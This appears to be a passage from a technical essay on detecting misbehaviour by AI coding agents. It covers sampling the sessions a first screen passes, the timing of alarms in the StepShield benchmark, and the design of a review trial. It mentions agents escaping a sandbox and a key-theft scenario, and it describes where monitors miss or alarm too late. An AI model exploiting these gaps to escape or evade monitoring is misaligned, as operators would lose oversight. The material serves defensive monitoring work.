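In a staged system, nobody reviews the sessions that the first stage passes, so the system can miss the same kind of misbehaviour for years. Reviewing a random sample of those sessions addresses this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines four layers of monitoring, from low-compute classifiers of a model's internal activity to automated investigation, followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer for further review.

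Each bad session found in a 5% sample represents about 20 bad sessions in the passed traffic. In the running example, the classifier passes 9,204 sessions, seven of them bad. A 5% sample has about 460 sessions and a 70% chance of including none of the seven. Finding none is weak evidence of high recall, because it would still be plausible if the classifier had missed almost 60 bad sessions, which would put its recall near 60%.

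The estimate becomes more precise as traffic accumulates. After a million sessions with the same rates, the sample should contain about 35 missed cases, which gives an estimate of 700 with a 95% interval of roughly 490 to 970. Together with the 9,300 cases the classifier caught, this puts recall between 91% and 95%. Operators with little traffic need a denser sample. They could review half of the sessions just below the threshold and 2% of the rest, counting each case found in the first group as 2 and each in the second as 50.

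Sampling can correct only for the first screen's errors. If the later check also misses a new form of misbehaviour, the estimate will leave it out even though the sample contains it. People therefore need to review part of the sample.

### When the alarm comes

An alarm raised the morning after a theft counts as much towards recall and precision as one raised during it. King and colleagues designed their detectors to audit completed sessions, so an alarm comes too late to stop anything within the session. The operator can still revoke a stolen key at that point, but can't undo an upload.

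In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured the timing of alarms directly. They had language models write 9,429 coding-agent sessions based on 127 incident patterns, and the first unauthorised step is marked in every bad session. Their early intervention rate is the share of detected bad sessions in which the first alarm comes at that step or within the next three steps. Alarms before the marked step get no credit, because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong.

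Four detectors were tested on 108 bad sessions and 108 matching good ones. The last column shows the share of all bad sessions that each detector flagged in time, calculated by multiplying recall by the early intervention rate.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Bad sessions flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
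| 23 categories of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Text patterns, with the judge for uncertain cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 30% |

The text patterns had respectable recall, but their first alarm came on average five steps before the violation, and an alarm at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 0.24. Most of their apparent detections were false alarms that happened to fall in sessions with a violation. Any study that scores whole sessions can count such false alarms as detections.

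The combined detector did much worse than the judge alone because it used the pattern-based result whenever that result had high confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the rules can only trigger an audit. A trained classifier in the first stage should probably be limited to the same role.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, but their evidence is limited to two sets of rules tested on generated sessions. They did not test a trained classifier or use system calls. At the 8.1% base rate they used, precision was 60% for the judge and 8.9% for the patterns. They consider this rate conservative, but their comparison relies partly on benchmarks designed to provoke harm. At a base rate of 1%, the judge's precision would be about 15%.

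A system-call classifier could score a session while it runs, perhaps after every 100 calls, which would produce about 35 scores in an average ACE session. If each score had a 1% false-positive rate and the errors were independent, 30% of satisfactory sessions would raise at least one false alarm. In practice, errors within a session are often correlated, so the figure would be lower, but the operator still has to set the threshold for the whole series of scores. The classifier also needs training on unfinished sessions, because the totals that mark many attacks in ACE build up gradually.

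How quickly a monitor must raise an alarm depends on the harm. NDTV Profit reports that in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, the newer monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. That would have been early enough, but the company's misalignment monitors weren't active in the July evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The toy theft leaves far less time, because `connect` is the only call between reading the key and sending it. To prevent the theft, a monitor would have to hold the connection until it had classified the trace, so every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

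### A trial with a fixed number of alarms

Whether published error rates are good enough depends mostly on the base rate, the share of sessions that contain misbehaviour, which the studies set by design. An operator could estimate its own base rate by reviewing a random sample of ordinary sessions, then compare detectors by how much misbehaviour each finds for the same amount of human review.

Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions a day and staff can review 50 alarms. To compare a trained classifier, a one-class model, an LLM judge, and a classifier followed by a judge, the operator would take the 50 highest-scoring sessions from each. Reviewers wouldn't know which approach had selected a session, and they would also check a random sample of the rest. The operator would occasionally add a staged incident to test whether reviewers were still paying attention. The results should include the time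 from the first unauthorised act to the alarm, and what the staff prevented.

If ten sessions a day were bad and the classifier's 50 daily alarms included eight of them, its precision would be only 16%, but it would catch most of the misbehaviour without exceeding the number of alarms the operator had agreed to review. That would require a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, roughly 17 times lower than 7.1%. If the classifier found only one or two of the ten but the classifier and judge together found six, trained classifiers would be useful as a first screen, not as a source of alarms. If bad sessions were so rare that every approach found one a month, the reviewers' time might be better spent on restricting what agents can reach.
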